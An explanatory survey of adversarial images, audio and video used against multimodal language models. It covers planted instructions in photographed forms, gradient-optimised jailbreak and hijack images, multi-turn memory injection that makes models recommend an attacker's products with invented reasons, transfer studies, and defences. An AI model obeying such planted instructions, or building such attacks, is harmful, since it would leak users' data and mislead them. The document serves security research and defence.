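# Adversarial images, audio and video: how they steer AI systems and whether they mislead human reviewers

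## How AI models take in images, sound and video, and what counts as an attack

Adversarial images, audio and video are files created or altered to make an AI system do something its user or developer did not intend. For example, a user might photograph a paper form and ask an AI assistant which fields are still blank. Near the bottom of the form, a line in the same type as the rest tells the assistant to email the user's details to an outside address. The user did not write that line and may not have noticed it. The assistant receives the line along with the user's request and may act on either.

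The assistant in this example runs on a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. An audio-language model takes sound as input directly, without first transcribing it. Developers connect both kinds to email, browsers and other software through tool calls, which are structured outputs that trigger actions in other programs. A line on a form can therefore cause the assistant to send a message as well as give a strange answer.

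### From a photograph to a row of vectors

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up each token's vector in a table. There is no such table for images, so the system computes their vectors from the pixels. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), in which Google DeepMind describes a family of models with downloadable weights, gives enough detail to follow the photographed form through each step.

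The software first shrinks the photograph to fit a maximum number of image tokens, which in Gemma 4 can range from 70 to 1,120, while roughly keeping its proportions. With a maximum of 280, a photograph of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels shrinks to 672 by 912, about 5% of the original pixel count. The software then cuts the smaller picture into 2,394 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image or sound into vectors, produces one vector per patch, and each vector also reflects what surrounds the patch. Finally, the system combines the vectors from each three-by-three block of patches into one, which leaves 266 vectors for the whole photograph.

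Other model families differ in the details. Gemma 3 turns each image into 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* by Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses a small network to merge two-by-two blocks of features and also feeds visual features directly into the first three layers of its language model.

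The last step is the one that matters most for security. In the notation of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), an encoder f turns the image x into patch vectors V = f(x), and a trained projector P maps these into the space of the text vectors, giving P(V). The language model then receives a single sequence:

X = [ṽ₁, …, ṽₙ, t₁, …, tₘ]

Here the ṽ are the projected image vectors and the t are the text token vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises an earlier Qwen model, describes the patch vectors as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token".

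A printed word on the form contributes to a handful of vectors, and the model has learned in training to recover the word from them. No step in this process produces a transcript of the form. The model's accuracy depends on resolution. On InfographicVQA, a test of questions about text-heavy graphics, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scores 88.4 with 1,120 image tokens and 58.7 with 280.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. The same Gemma 4 12B passes raw image patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication and straight into the language model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined that model and a second one, Inkling-Small, to find out which layers do the encoder's work. They changed the text and images accompanying a recording and measured how much the model's internal representation of the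 recording changed. In Gemma 4 12B it hardly changed through the first 12 of 48 layers, because the early layers had taken over the encoder's job. Removing the encoder makes the model simpler, but image, sound and text still end up in one sequence.

### Sound and video

Older voice assistants transcribed speech and passed on the text, which lost acoustic information. Audio-language models take in the sound itself, which developers prepare in two main ways.

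Language models can receive sound as continuous features or as discrete audio tokens. The smaller Gemma 4 models use continuous features. They process sound in chunks of 40 milliseconds, or 25 per second, and an encoder computes vectors from these chunks that go to the language model as they are. To produce discrete tokens, a component called a quantiser replaces each feature vector with an entry from a fixed list, which the language model treats as another word in an enlarged vocabulary. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) divides these tokens into phonetic tokens, which mostly preserve what a speaker said, and codec tokens, which come from audio compression and preserve more of how it sounded. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) explains that developers can also obtain discrete tokens by clustering the output of an existing speech encoder. A few models combine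 continuous features and discrete tokens.

Attacks are harder to compute in the usual way when a model converts audio into discrete tokens rather than continuous features. Continuous features shift gradually as the waveform changes, but a token stays the same until it jumps to another.

Video reaches a model as frames.

### One sequence for instructions and data

Developers try to show the model who supplied each part of the sequence by inserting markers that open and close the turns of the system, the user and any outside tool. They also train the model to give each source a different level of authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) contrasts this with conventional software, which separates code from data by design, and concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Are You Reading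 the Right Thing?* (2026) attributes the lack of a hard boundary to the architecture, in which sources with different levels of trust share one token sequence and pass through the same layers.

Images make the labelling even harder. The photograph normally sits inside the user's turn because the user attached it, so the stranger's line in it carries the user's label. Even a model that followed every marker perfectly would treat that line as the user's.

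For text, one study found that a passage's style outweighed its role marker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models. They used identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct marker, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation carried the user's marker.

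This confusion also correlated with successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. A further experiment suggests that the confusion is a cause. When the team reworded planted text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. All of this work used text, so it is still unclear how far the same mechanism applies to a sentence inside a photograph.

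The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that attacks can't be perfectly prevented in any model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, and training can greatly change that rate.

### What training can change

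Current models treat instructions in images differently from instructions in text, and the difference comes from training. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models harmless instructions, such as a word to reply with. When given only one instruction, the models followed it almost every time, whether it came as text or as an image of text. The team then tested 21 pairs of incompatible instructions, giving both at once, one as text and the other as an image. Every model favoured the text, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

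To find the cause, the same researchers compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to do what it is asked. In Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of planted instructions from 2.4% to 69.0% when they came as text, but only from 0% to 4.8% when they came as images. Developers had taught the model to follow text instructions but had mostly given it images to describe. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions presented as images was enough to make three models 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow planted instructions in images. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to operate a computer from screenshots may well have the same effect.

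A learned preference also varies a great deal between models. The team tried using it as a defence by converting all untrusted text into images. This cut the attacks' success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 97.6% to 9.5%, but on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only from 100% to 97.8%. People and automated tools had refined these attacks in response to the models' behaviour. The defence does nothing for the photographed form, which is already an image.

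Developers can instead train models directly to rank instructions. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) rewarded two Qwen3-VL models for putting the system's instruction first whenever the user's conflicted with it. Some training sets gave the user's instruction as text, some as an image, and some mixed the two. One test used an attack that hides a harmful request by splitting it between image and text. Against the smaller model, this attack succeeded 29.0% of the time before training, 11.2% after text-only training, 7.4% after image-only training and 5.4% after mixed training. Mixed training did best in most comparisons, though image-only training was slightly ahead on the larger model in this test (4.2% against 4.4%).

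These results concern users who attack the model themselves, so they do not fully apply to the form. The models were trained to treat any instruction in an image as part of the user's input. That is sensible when the user made the image, but when a stranger made it, the model gives the stranger's instructions the same authority as the user's.

Attackers can still trick models fine-tuned on separators, whether or not they have access to the weights, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a limit that would remain even with perfect separation. An assistant has to use the form's contents to do its job, so a false account number on the form can end up in a payment even though the assistant followed only the user's instructions.

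### The stranger and the user as attackers

Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party plants instructions in material that a user's model reads. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its own safety rules. Some authors count jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection, while Zhang and colleagues use "direct" for instructions planted in a document that the user supplies. Because the terms vary, it is useful to distinguish attacks by who is attacking whom.

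Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the consequences of the difference in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Someone attempting a jailbreak controls the whole input, including the question. No other task competes with the attack, and there is no user to hide it from, but the attacker has to overcome the model's training to refuse.

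A third-party attacker controls only the file, so the planted instruction has to override the user's own request, whose wording the attacker cannot foresee. The user is often present and may look at the picture or listen to the recording, so the attack often has to go unnoticed. But it may never trigger the safety rules, because the planted instruction can ask for an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that is harmful only because the request came from the attacker instead of the user.

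Experiments do not always reproduce these conditions. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed instructions in photographs and submitted them to GPT-4-turbo, now an old model. Each query was one image with no accompanying text. The planted instruction had to override the model's default behavior of describing pictures, which is easier to override than a user's explicit request.

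### Three ways a file can carry an instruction

The line on the form is legible text. The attacker writes words into the picture, or speaks them in a recording, and relies on the model to recognise them. Written text can be conspicuous, or small and faint enough for a person to overlook.

An attacker can also use a perturbation instead of words. A perturbation is a small change to pixels or sound samples, computed to alter a model's output. Researchers limit it with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one value. For images, they write the budget as a fraction. A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. A computer searches within that limit for a change that makes the attacker's chosen output more likely. A person looking at the result may see the original picture or a slightly grainy version of it, with no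 added text.

The remaining route is preprocessing, the steps a system applies to a file before the model receives it. In the Gemma 4 example, the resized image had about a twentieth as many pixels as the photograph on the user's screen. Each pixel in the resized image is a weighted blend of pixels from the original. An attacker who knows the blending rule can, in principle, design the original so that the resized image the model receives shows something different from what the user sees.

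### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can calculate how each pixel or sound sample affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Black-box attackers often build the attack on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and then try it on the real target. An attack that works on a model other than the one it was built on is said to transfer. Chen and colleagues used this approach when they prepared audio on their own machines and used it on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. Some providers publish models closely related to the ones they sell, which makes a good surrogate easier to find.

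The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, and these definitions differ widely. Suppose a tester gives an assistant 100 photographed forms, each with a planted instruction to email the user's details to a certain address. In 70 trials the reply differs from the reply to a clean form, in 40 the reply includes the address, and in 6 the assistant sends the email. The attack success rate is 70% if success means that the output changed, 40% if it means that the target phrase appeared, and 6% if it means that the assistant carried out the action.

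The looser measures also count replies that few people would call successful attacks. Models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next, so some of the 70 changed replies would have changed anyway. Some of the 40 replies containing the address may be warnings to the user about a suspicious line. Published criteria cover much of the range from loose to strict.

| Study | What counts as a successful attack |
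|---|---|
| Nagaraja and colleagues | The model gives the output the attacker specified |
| Sansoterra and colleagues | Another model rates the answer 5 out of 5 for compliance with a harmful request |
| Zhang and colleagues, test with uploaded documents | The model issues a call to the target tool, whatever details the call contains |
| Ye and colleagues, test with an agent | The agent uploads the user's file to a remote server |

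The number of tries matters as much as the criterion. In the split-request test, Sansoterra and colleagues' larger untrained model failed in 13.2% of cases on a single attempt, and in 38.6% when a success in any of three attempts counted. The effort put into the attack can matter even more. Fixed attack texts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.5% of cases on AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents. On the banking tasks from the same test, the rate was 97.6% when Zhang and colleagues counted a case as lost if any text from their refined pool worked.

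### The separate question about people

The attacks described so far target models, but attacks can also target people, and evidence of their effect then has to come from people. Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. A reviewer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output, or the evidence offered for it, is acceptable. For example, an insurance clerk might check an AI assistant's decision on a claim against a photograph of the damage. If the photograph is synthetic, the clerk may approve a decision that should have been rejected.

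Researchers study whether manipulated material misleads people by showing them real and manipulated examples and recording how often they judge them wrongly. An attack success rate measured on a model cannot replace this error rate, because a perturbation that redirects a model may not change a human viewer's judgment. A fabricated photograph may also convince a reviewer without containing any instruction to a model.

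## Images optimised to control open models

By 2023, researchers had known for about a decade that small changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier mislabel it. Because a vision-language model writes text rather than choosing a label, the same kind of change can make it insult the user, repeat a phishing message or write out a tool call. Between June and September 2023, four research teams demonstrated this on open models, whose weights anyone can download. All four computed their images in much the same way.

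### How an attacker computes the image

The attacker starts with an ordinary image x, a prompt p that a user might type, and a target output y*, the text the attacker wants to see. The model M assigns a probability to every possible output. The loss L is a number that falls as the probability of y* rises. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss as small as possible while keeping every change within the budget ε:

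minimise L(M(x + δ, p), y*) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A third-party attacker usually adds up the loss over many plausible prompts and looks for one image that works for all of them.

The standard way to solve this problem is projected gradient descent. Every operation between the pixels and the output is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows for all pixel values at once whether raising or lowering each one slightly would reduce the loss. The attacker moves each value a small step in the better direction, returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one, and repeats. One step looks like this:

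x ← Π[x − α · sign(∇ₓL)]

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the permitted range. The model stays unchanged.

Even a tight budget allows a vast number of different images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up to 8 levels in either direction, which gives it up to 17 possible levels. That allows about 17^150,528 images, a number with roughly 185,000 digits. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compared images with text on one early model, MiniGPT-4, where an image takes up 32 tokens. With no limit on the changes, the image can take about 10^362,507 forms, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations.

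### Why words are harder to search

The larger space of possible images helps an attacker only because the gradient can guide the search. Changing a pixel value by one level usually changes the loss slightly. In text, the attacker has to replace one word with another, and the gradient gives only a rough idea of which replacement would help. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attack with 32 tokens of text, it took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than an image attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

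Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, examined the weakness of text attacks more closely. They let two leading search methods change up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, produce toxic phrases. The better method succeeded 8% of the time. Either Vicuna was robust or the search was poor, so the team tested the methods on an older model, GPT-2, using cases that brute force had already solved. The better method solved only 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failures on Vicuna were poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

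Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text attack might succeed where these had failed. Later that year, *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared its images with a newer text method, which had an 82% success rate on one kind of jailbreak. The gap between image and text attacks in 2023 therefore came partly from the search methods of the time and partly from the difference between the two media.

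### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues published first. They treated the user as the attacker and wanted a single image that would make a model comply with harmful requests in general. Their target outputs were 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They optimised a picture of a panda to make the model more likely to produce those sentences, limiting the change to each pixel to 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255 of its full range. They also optimised an image that started as random noise, with no limit on the changes.

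The team tested the images on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful requests, drawing ten answers to each and judging them by hand. At 16/255, the share of harmful answers rose from 26.2% to 61.5% for attacks on social groups, from 48.9% to 58.9% for disinformation, and from 50.1% to 80.0% for violence and crime. The model's safety training was already weak, since it complied with half of the requests about violence even when shown the untouched panda.

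A version of LLaVA built on the more thoroughly trained LLaMA-2-Chat is a better test. Qi and colleagues gave it 1,225 text openings known to provoke toxic continuations, and an automated classifier rated 9.2% of its outputs as toxic. Adding the strongest of their images raised that share to 52.3%.

The image was optimised using insults, yet it also made MiniGPT-4 more likely to explain how to commit a murder. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the attack's similarity to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising part of its input and leaving its weights unchanged. As in prompt tuning, the image's vectors need not match the vector of any word. A few dozen examples were enough to produce a panda image that seems to have encouraged harmful behaviour in general.

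Carlini and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in June 2023, tested the models' worst-case behaviour. They attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, aiming for replies that began with a chosen toxic phrase. They started from images of random noise and set no effective limit on how much the attack could change them. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on every model, though a reply counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in it.

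Instead of a budget, the team reported how much the final image differed from the starting image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of only about 3 to 4.5.

In July, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is the victim, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. A user might receive a picture by email or find a recording on a website, and then ask a chatbot about it. The team first put a written or spoken instruction into the file, but neither LLaVA nor PandaGPT, which accepts sound as well as images, acted on it. They also tried to make the file's vectors match those of a written instruction. This failed because the encoders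 for images and sound produce vectors unlike those for text.

Optimising the perturbation for a chosen output did work. In the simpler version, the file made the model reply with a message the attacker had chosen. One image and one recording each caused PandaGPT to reply with a phishing message. In the other version, the file made the model's first reply include a statement that it would follow the attacker's instruction. Chatbots process the earlier conversation before each new answer, so this statement led the model to follow the instruction in later replies. One image caused LLaVA to talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation, and one recording caused PandaGPT to keep mentioning Italy.

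Bagdasaryan and colleagues present these results as proofs of concept on the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models. They set no limit on the perturbation and reported no success rate, and the user could read the planted instruction in the first reply. Still, the recordings showed that the method works on audio as well as images. Later work on voice assistants developed it much further.

Bailey and colleagues reported systematic measurements in September. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which they imagined as a personal assistant with access to email. They optimised images for four goals at a range of budgets and tested them on requests not used in the optimisation.

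| Largest change to a pixel value | Repeats a set message | Writes an email command containing the user's request | Complies with a harmful request | Answers as though a false fact were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
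| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

For the first three goals, the attack barely works at 2/255 and works most of the time at 4/255. The first goal required the model to output the set message exactly, and the second required a valid email command that included the user's whole request. The experiment did not send any emails. Jailbreaks became less successful when the size of the pixel changes was not limited. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the optimisation then fitted the opening words of a compliant answer so closely that the model repeated them and never went on to help.

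The false fact was that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. A list of sample answers can't easily capture a changed belief like this, so the team trained the image to reproduce the probabilities the model gave when it read the claim as text. With the least restricted images, the model also drew consequences from the claim, naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. The paper's summary reports success rates above 80% for all four goals, but the false fact reached that rate only when there was no limit on pixel changes. The test had 20 questions, so the 5% success rate under a limit of 8/255 represents one answer.

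An attacker may control only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels in a fixed place, about 7% of the image, produced the set message 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image. The images also failed completely on models that weren't used to optimise them, a limit that later attacks tried to overcome.

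### Slanted answers that stay on topic

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) describes images that control the tone or slant of a model's answers while the model continues to answer the user's question. For example, an attacker can alter a chart of a share price so that the model interprets it favourably or unfavourably. The aim is to avoid making users suspicious, as a chatbot probably would if it answered a question about a photograph with a fixed advertisement.

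The method changes only the target outputs in the objective. For each of 15 pictures, the team had ChatGPT write 100 questions that a user might ask and answer them with the desired slant. They optimised the picture on 40% of the question-answer pairs and tested it on the rest. No single sentence could match all the target answers, so the perturbation had to produce whatever they had in common.

The team tried twelve goals on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with a perturbation limit of 32/255. This is four times the limit in the 8/255 example, so the perturbation is easier to see. Each cell below gives the share of answers that met the goal with a clean image alone, with a clean image and a written instruction, and with the perturbed image.

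| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise an investment scheme | 0 / 36 / 51% | 0 / 9 / 33% | 0 / 1 / 49% |
| Answer in Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80% | 0 / 1 / 21% | 0 / 1 / 37% |
| Take a Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45% | 0 / 27 / 18% | 0 / 13 / 27% |
| Sound positive | 18 / 61 / 44% | 13 / 68 / 41% | 11 / 36 / 43% |
| Sound negative | 16 / 16 / 33% | 3 / 25 / 5% | 26 / 2 / 18% |

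The images performed unevenly against written instructions, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The images did much better for advertisements and worse for a positive tone on two of the three models. On InstructBLIP, the image meant to make answers negative produced fewer negative answers than the clean picture did. Some of the images' advantage comes from how badly these models followed written instructions. The researchers suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities of the underlying language model, such as answering in Spanish, and that the perturbation restored them.

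ChatGPT, acting as judge, rated about 96% of the answers as relevant to both the question and the picture, compared with none for images made with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method at the same budget. A tighter budget weakened the effect. At 16/255, 26% of MiniGPT-4's answers were positive, compared with 44% at 32/255 and 18% for the clean image. The study did not test whether people find the slanted answers plausible or persuasive.

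### Images that act several turns later

A chatbot usually keeps an image in its context for the whole conversation, so the image can influence answers long after the user has stopped asking about it. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this. A user finds an attractive photograph online, asks a model where it was taken and gets the correct answer. Many turns later, the user asks which stock to buy, and the model recommends the one the attacker chose.

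The objective has two parts. The perturbed image x̃ must make an ordinary answer yₐ likely for a first question pₐ, and the planted answer yₜ likely for a later question pₜ that follows a conversation c:

maximise log P(yₐ | pₐ, x̃) + log P(yₜ | c, pₜ, x̃)

The first part stops the planted answer from appearing too early. Schlarmann and Hein also varied the length of the conversation c during optimisation, up to eight turns, so that the image would not depend on the trigger question coming at a particular point.

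The attack was tested with a budget of 8/255 on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are much newer than the models of 2023. The tests used two sets of 20 images, one of everyday scenes and one of lesser-known landmarks. The four planted answers recommended a phone, a car that does not exist, a political party and a stock. An attempt counted as successful only if the planted answer appeared after the trigger question and no related keyword appeared in any earlier turn.

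The attack produced working images for every model and every planted answer. Some worked in conversations of up to 27 turns, more than three times the length used in the optimisation, and after more than 10,000 tokens of unrelated text. Rewording both questions reduced the success rate slightly. The attack generally worked less well on Qwen3-VL than on the older Qwen2.5-VL. The models' answers often included made-up reasons for the planted recommendation, including for the car that does not exist.

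Schlarmann and Hein removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. An image optimised only for the planted answer, as in earlier work, failed almost completely after the first turn. Also optimising for the ordinary first answer helped in very short conversations. Including a conversation of fixed length in the optimisation helped much more, and varying its length gave the best results, especially in long conversations.

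A moderate success rate may be enough for this attacker, who can prepare many images, test them on a copy of the model and publish only those that work, but who needs the weights of the target or of the model it derives from. Perturbed images made for Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. The tests covered conversations with a single image, so they do not show whether more images would weaken the effect.

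### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

The main defence against these attacks is to retrain the encoder. Many open vision-language models, including LLaVA, rely on an encoder called CLIP, and a perturbation works by changing the vectors that CLIP produces. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduces a training method called FARE that tries to keep those vectors stable. With f₀ as the original encoder and f as the new one, the training solves this problem:

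minimise over f the largest value of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² for any δ within the budget

In each round, FARE's training finds the perturbation that pushes the new encoder's vectors furthest from the original encoder's, then adjusts the new encoder to bring them back. This requires no labels. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to keep assigning perturbed pictures to the right category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that TeCoA overfits and that FARE reduces this problem by not using text labels. The paper proposes a successor that uses text in training again, but in a better form than category names.

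*Robust CLIP* describes FARE encoders trained at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. In the paper's example, LLaVA with the 4/255 encoder resists an attack and still gives a good answer. Bailey and colleagues could control an ordinary LLaVA at 4/255 but hardly at all at 2/255, so an encoder that resists attacks at 4/255 would force an attacker to make larger and more visible changes.

Attackers can still make larger changes, however. Schlarmann and Hein used 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues used 32/255. Qi and colleagues point out that someone attempting a jailbreak has no reason to limit the size of the change. A more stable encoder also cannot remove an instruction written legibly in the picture, because it is designed to preserve what the picture shows.

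Making a model resistant also tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training substantially lowered accuracy even on a basic classification test, and they suggest this is one reason developers have rarely adopted it. FARE limits the loss because its objective also penalises changes to the vectors of unperturbed images. Resistance has been difficult to achieve even in classifiers. Bailey and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories, the best model's accuracy on images perturbed by up to 8/255 rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

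A defence needs testing against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to get around the defence. Many earlier defences appeared to work only because they made the gradient useless to attackers, and new attacks then broke them under the same conditions. FARE's training includes part of this test, because every round attacks the encoder in its current state. But these training attacks try to move the encoder's vectors as far as possible, while a real attacker wants a particular output from the language model and may find a smaller shift that produces it.

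Developers can also clean the image before the encoder receives it, which requires no retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the share of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for clean images. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then has an image-generating model reconstruct it, gave the same figure. Random noise alone raised the share to 66% according to the paper's table, although the text lists it among the successful defences.

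Qi and colleagues also tested DiffPure on their jailbreak images for MiniGPT-4. For the image made with no limit on pixel changes, it reduced the rate of toxic outputs from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, slightly below the 34.8% for a harmless picture. For the image whose pixel changes were limited to 16/255, the rate fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on how much noise they added.

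These results come from attackers who had not prepared for the defence. Zhang and colleagues then used a technique from Bailey and colleagues, putting the perturbation into a patch that could appear anywhere in the picture. With this patch, 52% of the answers were still positive after JPEG compression, and 25% after DiffPure. The patch is plainly visible, so a user might notice it. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can evade these defences with a perturbation that people would overlook.

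## Whether optimised images work on models the attacker cannot inspect

The attackers in the previous section calculated their images from the target model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their commercial models private, so an attacker has to optimise the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. It was reasonable to expect this because perturbed images often transfer between image classifiers, and in 2023 researchers used open language models to find text jailbreaks that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

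### A large search for transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer among more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most of the models belonged to or extended the Prismatic family, whose members combine different encoders, language models and training data. This let the team check which shared parts help an image to transfer. They optimised each image on pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. Claude 3 Opus then judged whether the model's answers to new requests were both harmful and useful to the person asking.

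Every image worked on the model it was made for. None of the images made on a single model transferred to another, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. The team then optimised images on eight models at once, a technique that improves transfer between classifiers. They did this for three groups of eight, and each image jailbroke every model in its group but no others. Attacking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as attacking one.

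Optimised images transferred only between models that were almost copies. In one test, four models started with the same encoder, the same language model and the same projector connecting the two. One was then trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus more. An image made for the single-dataset model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for.

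Further training weakened the effect. An image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. The image did not transfer at all to a model that started from the same parts but whose projector was trained first alone, then together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how image vectors enter the language model.

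Images optimised on eight near-copies of the target transferred almost completely, except to the model with the separately trained projector. This matters for companies that build products on open models. Schlarmann and Hein's images, for example, still worked after other developers had fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, and researchers have found partial transfer between related audio models. This approach helps an attacker much less when no model related to the target is public.

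Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say a different optimisation method might have changed their findings. They also examined an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues that had reported successful transfer. Niu's team counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests without an image, the model wrote almost the same harmful answer.

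### Changed answers and delivered messages

Liu and Lao (2026) also address scoring in *VisInject*, asking how often an attack that changes a model's answer also delivers the attacker's message.

Liu and Lao first optimise an image to make a group of open models produce a chosen phrase, whatever the user asks. The result doesn't look like a real photograph, so a pretrained network then converts it into a faint perturbation that can be added to any picture, with a budget of 16/255. Seven phrases and three groups of models gave 21 optimised images, and adding each one's perturbation to seven ordinary pictures gave 147 altered pictures. Liu and Lao asked the models 15 harmless questions about each picture and compared the answers with those for the unaltered version, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

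A text-comparison program classed the answers in 66.4% of the pairs (about 4,390) as disturbed. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found some trace of the attacker's content in only 50 pairs (0.756%) and the exact or nearly exact target phrase in 2 (0.030%).

The attack success rate would be 66% if it counted every change to the model's normal answer, but close to zero if it counted only answers that showed the user the particular web address the attacker needed. Reporting only one of these rates would therefore be misleading. Many of the changes in the 66% were harmless differences in wording, and the rate fell to 46.6% when the judge model counted only substantial changes.

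In 31 of the 50 traces, the answer only touched on the attacker's theme. For example, when the target phrase was a false claim about an election, a model described an ordinary photograph as a collage of text that included the word "PRESIDENT". Another 17 contained something of the right kind, such as an account number where the attacker wanted a card number. The remaining two were verbatim, and both involved a web address and the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the one Liu and Lao describe in detail, the user had asked the model to extract all the text from a screenshot of code.

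In Liu and Lao's test, the four documents and screenshots produced 29 traces and the three photographs produced 21, about seven per picture in both groups. Liu and Lao conclude that the successes cluster on documents and screenshots. These figures do not support that conclusion for traces in general, though it may be true of the clearest cases.

The method partly explains the very low rate of verbatim success. Liu and Lao acknowledge that the second stage partly erases the target, because the pretrained network preserves the general type of content better than the exact words. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised their images directly, usually obtained the exact message at a much smaller budget. The models in *VisInject* were also small, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

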